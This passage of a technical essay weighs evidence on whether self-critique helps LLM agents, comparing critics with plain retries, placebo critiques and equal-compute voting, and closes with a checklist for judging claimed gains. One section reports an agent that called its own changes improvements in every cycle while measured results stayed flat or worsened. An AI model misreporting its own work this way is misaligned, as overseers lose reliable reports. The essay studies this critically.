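Keeping the critic, so that the 8B agent could revise with its own critiques, still raised the agent's success from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop. Critics with 20 and 32 billion parameters did about as well but wrote several times as much. These revisions are full second attempts after a known failure, so they can't disrupt a good run, and some would have succeeded by luck even without a critique.

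In a comparison closer to live use, Saeidi and colleagues trained agents on successful customer-service runs with critiques, then tested the same agents with and without a critic that checks each action before the agent takes it. All the training tasks came from retail.

| Domain (number of tasks) | 4B agent, one run | 4B agent, all four runs | 8B agent, one run | 8B agent, all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
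| Retail (114) | 26.1% → 28.3% | 16.5% → 9.6% | 30.0% → 29.8% | 14.8% → 13.0% |
| Airline (50) | 19.0% → 27.5% | 12.0% → 10.0% | 9.5% → 20.5% | 6.0% → 12.0% |
| Telecom (18) | 26.4% → 29.2% | 16.7% → 16.7% | 30.6% → 38.9% | 11.1% → 27.8% |
| Telehealth (20) | 33.8% → 28.8% | 30.0% → 20.0% | 37.5% → 32.5% | 30.0% → 25.0% |

Each cell shows the success rate without the critic, then with it. In retail, the critic added little or made the agent less reliable, as one would expect if the agent had already learned the critic's lessons. Elsewhere, it helped in some domains and hurt in others. The largest gain was in telecom, from 11.1% to 27.8%, a difference of three tasks.

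Training the agent to absorb critiques therefore seems better for familiar tasks, because it saves a model call at every step and can't interrupt a good run. A run-time critic may be worth keeping for tasks that differ from the training data, if the pilot test supports it. Absorbing critiques doesn't make the agent a better judge of its own work, though. ICRL's agent makes fewer mistakes, but nobody measured whether it notices the ones it still makes.

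Most of these agents had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and worked in short simulations. RePro allowed at most 15 steps in WebShop and Sokoban and 50 in ALFWorld. The simulations also supplied a reliable score after every run, which all of these training methods need. To train the calendar agent this way, a developer would first need a large set of similar bugs, with tests good enough to distinguish a real fix from one that only looks correct.

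## Testing self-critique against a plain action loop

An agent with a critic uses more computation than a plain action loop, reads more text before acting, and may get information that the plain loop lacks. Any of these differences can raise its success rate even if the critic's judgments are worthless. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much of the reported benefit comes from the judgments.

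### The early dispute

Much of the argument concerned Reflexion, in which the agent writes a lesson after a failed attempt. Shinn and colleagues reported gains of 22 percentage points in ALFWorld and 20 points on HotPotQA. Their agent also solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The agent has to know that it failed before it can write a lesson, and how it found out depended on the task. On HotPotQA, the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one. In programming, the agent ran tests it had written itself. In ALFWorld, it relied on the simple rule for stuck agents, which also ended attempts that took more than 30 actions.

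In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much self-correction depends on knowing the right answer. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review and revise their answers up to twice. In one version, revision stopped as soon as the answer was correct. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

| Test and model | First answer | Revision stops when right | Model decides, two rounds |
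|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| School mathematics: GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| Common sense: GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Common sense: GPT-4 | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotPotQA: GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| HotPotQA: GPT-4 | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule makes disruptions impossible, because the model never gets to revise a correct answer. Even guessing would raise the score under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options, so two guesses among the other four would fix half of the wrong answers and raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, almost as high as its actual result.

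Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. On a constrained writing task, the prompts from Self-Refine raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When the first prompt had better instructions, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, applied similar objections to the whole field. They found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct its own work on general tasks without outside information. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks that are unusually easy to check. They classed Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment as unrealistic because it used the correct answers, but accepted its game and programming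 experiments as fair uses of outside feedback. The ALFWorld experiment also had a control in which the plain agent got a fresh attempt whenever the rule ended one. That agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

### What reasoning models changed

Unlike many newer models, the models in this dispute did not reason at length before answering. The newer models write many apparent self-checks, but these rarely correct anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once a reasoning model has a candidate answer, its later reflections mostly repeat or justify it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined the checks that two open models made after answering. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In *RefineBench* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 got worse over repeated rounds of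 unguided revision, and it checked its work much less from the second round on.

Other results are more favorable. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports gains on planning tasks, and nearly five more points when the model takes a vote over several critiques. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks with explicit constraints that a model can easily check, though it didn't compare revision with fresh attempts. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on a test of causal reasoning, but the paper doesn't treat the difference as statistically established.

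*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests one reason stronger models may gain less. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's. More of DeepSeek's errors were in its logic or in how it set up the problem, and these are harder to notice on rereading.

The claim that models can't correct their reasoning is therefore too broad, but asking a model to recheck its answer is still an unreliable way to improve it. Agents are in a better position than the models in these tests, because every action returns an observation that may reveal a mistake. For agents, the practical question is whether a critique helps more than using the same resources for something else.

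### The controls in a fair test

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same tasks, model, tools and instructions | The critic's version had an easier job or a better prompt |
| Equal total spending | Extra attempts or longer reasoning would have helped as much |
| Several runs of each task, with different random seeds | One version was lucky |
| No access to the true outcome | The gain came from knowing when to stop or which attempt to keep |
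| A placebo critique | The pause or the extra text helped, whatever the critique contained |

The plain loop should be as good as the developer can make it without a critic, with a counter of remaining steps, for example. Total compute includes the critic's tokens, the extra steps that follow a critique, and any attempts the system discards. Both versions may use whatever tests the agent could run in real work, but neither may have access to the hidden tests that decide the result.

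A placebo critique should match the real one in everything but its content. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a careful placebo for models that write software tests. It has the same template, number of rounds, length of history and number of detected faults as the real feedback, but the researchers randomly reassign which faults go with which inputs.

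A misleading placebo can do harm, as the wrong diagnoses in *RIPPLE* did, and real feedback then looks better by comparison. A fair test therefore also needs a third group of runs that receives no critique. If the critique arrives partway through, some runs should continue from the same step without a message, as in Li and colleagues' control for *From Uncertainty to Action*.

### A placebo test of progress estimates

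The cleanest placebo test on agents is the pilot study for RePro, a training method that has agents reassess their progress in hindsight. Ma and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.1 the same 256 WebShop tasks, with at most 30 actions per task. In the plain loop, the model only chose its next action. In the other conditions, the model first used a separate call to estimate its progress as a percentage and give a short reason, and the system added this reply to the prompt for the next action.

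In two of the conditions, the model also saw two demonstrations from its own successful runs on separate training tasks before estimating its progress. In the real version, the same model had read each whole run and then annotated every observation with a progress estimate. The placebo kept the instructions and observations but replaced the annotations with random percentages and invented reasons.

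| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Direct progress estimate | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Estimate guided by hindsight annotations | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Estimate guided by random annotations | 57.8% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.1 gained 4.5 points with hindsight annotations, but it also gained 2.5 points with the placebo, which used random annotations. At most 2.0 points therefore came from the content of the real ones. DeepSeek gained 2.2 points in total, of which the placebo accounts for 0.4. Examples of successful runs can evidently help an agent even when their progress figures are random.

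The remaining advantage of about two points is five tasks out of 256, which could easily be chance. If the two conditions had different outcomes on just a tenth of the tasks, a gap of five would be about one standard error. The two seeds do little to rule out chance because they changed only the choice of demonstrations and the random percentages. The harm from direct estimates is better supported, at about 10 tasks for DeepSeek and 17 for GPT-5.1. Another control, which assigned the agent a random percentage at each step and had the model write a reason for it, also did worse than the plain loop.

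The direct and guided estimates are harder to compare because the two calls had different information. The direct call contained the whole conversation, including the model's earlier estimates, while the guided call contained only the task, the current page and the demonstrations. Some of the harm may therefore have come from including the model's earlier mistakes in the prompt. In one run, after the same actions and observations, the direct estimate treated a color as already selected and put progress at 80%, while the guided estimate described the color as available and put progress at 45%.

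Ma and colleagues also tried the prompts on three small Qwen2.5 models, with mixed results.

| Condition | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Direct estimate | 1.2% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Random estimate | 0.8% | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| Hindsight annotations | 5.1% | 10.6% | 23.8% |
| Random annotations | 2.0% | 16.0% | 12.5% |

With the 3B model, real and random estimates did equally well, and hindsight annotations did worse than random ones. The strongest evidence that content can matter comes from the 7B model, which solved about 61 tasks with hindsight annotations and 32 with random ones. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance even if the two sets of solved tasks didn't overlap. Asking directly for progress estimates helped only the two smallest of the five models, and never clearly more than a random number did.

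### When feedback works but starting over works as well

A critique can beat its placebo and still be a poor use of computation. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied this with three very small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters). The test used 290 pairs of a model and a programming task that the model had already failed eight times out of eight. Each model then got four more attempts under several conditions.

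| What the model saw before trying again | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 26 |
| Its failing code | 8 |
| Its failing code and generic remarks | 11 |
| Its failing code and facts from running it | 26 |

The real facts led to 15 more solutions than the placebo of generic remarks. But they only made up for the harm the failing code had done, and the models did equally well when they started again with no feedback. These were weak models on tasks they had already failed eight times, and in a small separate sample the placebo did better. Still, without the first row, the experiment would have made the feedback look much more useful than it was.

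### Spending the same amount on more attempts

The simplest way to use extra computation on a question with a short answer is to ask it several times and take the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this method with seven others at equal token counts, testing Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of 150 mathematics problems. The 3B model's results on the harder set show why the choice of baseline matters.

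| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, sampled at random | 55.7% | 550 |
| One answer, always taking the likeliest next token | 61.3% | 550 |
| Reflexion | 62.0% | 2,592 |
| Most common of several sampled answers | 63.5% | 2,592 |

Reflexion appears to score 6.3 points higher than a single sampled answer. Most of that gain disappears when the single answer uses the same sampling setting as Reflexion, and a vote among sampled answers that uses the same amount of compute scores slightly higher than Reflexion.

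No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. With the 7B model, Self-Refine was 3.6 and 6.3 points worse on the two sets, and a version of Reflexion that always revised was 5.5 and 10.1 points worse. In an earlier test by Huang and colleagues, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other reached 83.0% on school mathematics with nine responses, while a vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

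Mirzaei also compared taking the most common of eight answers with asking the model to pick the best of the same eight. Taking the most common answer scored 5 to 17 points higher with the two smaller models, the smallest of which picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time. With the 7B model, the difference was only 1 to 2 points, which is within the noise. This suggests that an untrained judge may become useful as models improve.

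Majority voting often can't choose among an agent's finished attempts, because two correct patches rarely contain identical code, so another method is needed. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), by a team at OPPO, tested several ways to choose with GPT-4.1 on 165 GAIA tasks.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 55.8% |
| Reflection at every step | 55.2% |
| Reflection only after steps with very low scores | 56.4% |
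| Best of four complete runs | 63.0% |
| Best of four options at every step | 58.8% |
| Beam search, which keeps the best partial runs | 57.0% |
| Tree search over partial runs | 55.8% |

The paper presents selective reflection as beneficial, but it gained only one task, and reflection at two higher score thresholds did worse than the plain agent. Choosing among four complete runs gained 12 tasks but required about four times as many runs. The paper doesn't compare the two methods at equal cost, so reflection might look better per dollar if its one-task gain is real. A model that compared all four results side by side chose better than a vote (63.0% against 56.8%), the opposite of what Mirzaei found with small models. At least one of the four runs succeeded on about 69% of tasks.

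Search over partial runs probably gives weak results here because it depends on judging unfinished work. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) concludes that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics or coding. If the judge's scores are only weakly related to success, more search can lower accuracy.

### Lessons against plain retries

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Reflexion experiment with a strict retry control. Three models got up to six attempts at each task, and the two conditions shared the first attempt. After a failure, the Reflexion agent received its written lessons, while the control started again with no memory of the failure. The tests were 100 WebShop tasks and 640 small web tasks from MiniWoB.

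| Model | WebShop: retry → Reflexion | MiniWoB: retry → Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% → 51.0% | 87.3% → 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% → 55.0% | 82.5% → 85.9% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% → 46.0% | 82.5% → 81.2% |

The 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is well supported, with a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points. Both GLM results are in the opposite direction. In one WebShop case, the lessons kept an agent on an unsuccessful course for all six attempts, while the plain-retry agent tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Both conditions stopped at the first success, so they had equal access to the true outcome, which an agent in real work may not have.

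The value of plain retries also varies. Shinn and colleagues reported that retrying without reflection solved none of the HotPotQA questions their agents had initially failed. When Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, plain retries raised success from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and Reflexion reached 49%.

Self-critique compares more favorably with plain retries when the feedback is good or takes very little computation. The trained critic in *No More Stale Feedback* beat plain retries under the same token budget. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that its self-repair method beat plain retries with a similar number of runs, reaching 55.8% on GAIA with an average of 2.1 runs per task. That count leaves out the computation for reflection and for training an add-on to the model, so the methods' total budgets were not equal.

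In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checked symbolic mathematics as three models wrote it and undid steps that failed the check. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 points and used 6% to 7% more tokens, far fewer than a second attempt would need. The checker was a program, so the result supports early checking more than it supports self-critique.

### Tests on long-running work

The evidence is much weaker for runs of hours or longer. Anthropic compared a single agent that cost $9 with a system that cost $200, so the budgets weren't equal. The single agent could have made about 22 attempts for $200.

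Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change an agent made as it worked in repeated cycles. Either the agent judged the change itself, a strong model judged the work and the record of changes, or simulated users tested the result out of the agent's reach. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them.

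When the agent judged itself, it accepted every change, and later changes made its best version 19% worse. The stronger judge did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where success was visible in the work itself, the same judge accepted nothing it should have rejected. An outside measurement was therefore more useful than a stronger judge when the result depended on users.

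This was a small pilot, and it didn't compare a critic with a plain loop given equal resources. The simulated users also supplied the true result, whereas a developer would have to collect comparable data during real work. A six-week deployment of 61 cycles motivated Park and Choi. In it, the agent kept accepting its own work while real outcomes stagnated, but this was a single case without a control group.

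### Is a six-point gain real?

Suppose a plain agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and an agent with a critic solves 56 of the same tasks.

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 38 | 12 recoveries |
| Succeeds alone | 6 disruptions | 44 |

The 82 tasks with the same result in both versions say nothing about which is better. If the critic has no effect, each of the other 18 is equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction:

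p = 2 · [C(18,12) + C(18,13) + … + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 · 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24.

Here C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 18. A useless critic would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, and a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −2 to +14 points. Six recoveries and no disruptions would give the same six-point gain with a p of 0.03, so a report should give both counts. If the true recovery and disruption rates were 12% and 6%, a test would need about 400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level.

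In the ALFWorld results from Bai and colleagues, the agent's lessons changed the outcome of 28 of the 134 tasks, but the net gain was only two tasks (p ≈ 0.85). With the lessons, the agent solved 15 tasks that it missed without them, but missed 13 that it otherwise solved.

Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks in this calculation, because an agent tends to succeed at an easy task every time. The developer should average the runs of each task first, then estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. Bai and colleagues did this with families of similar tasks instead of single tasks, grouping the 640 MiniWoB cases into 64 families.

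### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

1. Check that the plain loop had the same model, tools, instructions and step counter. If the critic's prompt explains the task better, move that explanation into the first prompt and test again.
2. Find out who knew the true outcome during the run. Be wary if the system stopped at the first correct answer, retried only failed tasks or kept the attempt with the best official score.
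3. Add up all the spending, including critiques, repeated steps and discarded attempts, and look for a plain agent that spent the same total on fresh attempts.
4. Look for a placebo critique, and compare it with having no critique as well as with the real one.
5. Check how often the critic acted. In Mirzaei's test, the smallest model judged all of its answers correct, so Reflexion never revised anything and was really just a single attempt.
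6. Check whether the work improved or only its format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that accuracy can rise after a revision just because the grading program can now find the answer.
7. Ask for the recoveries and disruptions, the number of separate tasks and an interval for the gain.
8. Count the comparisons. Fifteen of Mirzaei's 36 looked significant on their own, but only two remained so after a correction for testing all 36.
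9. Compare the length of the runs with the intended work. A gain over 15 steps in a simulated shop may not carry over to a day of programming.
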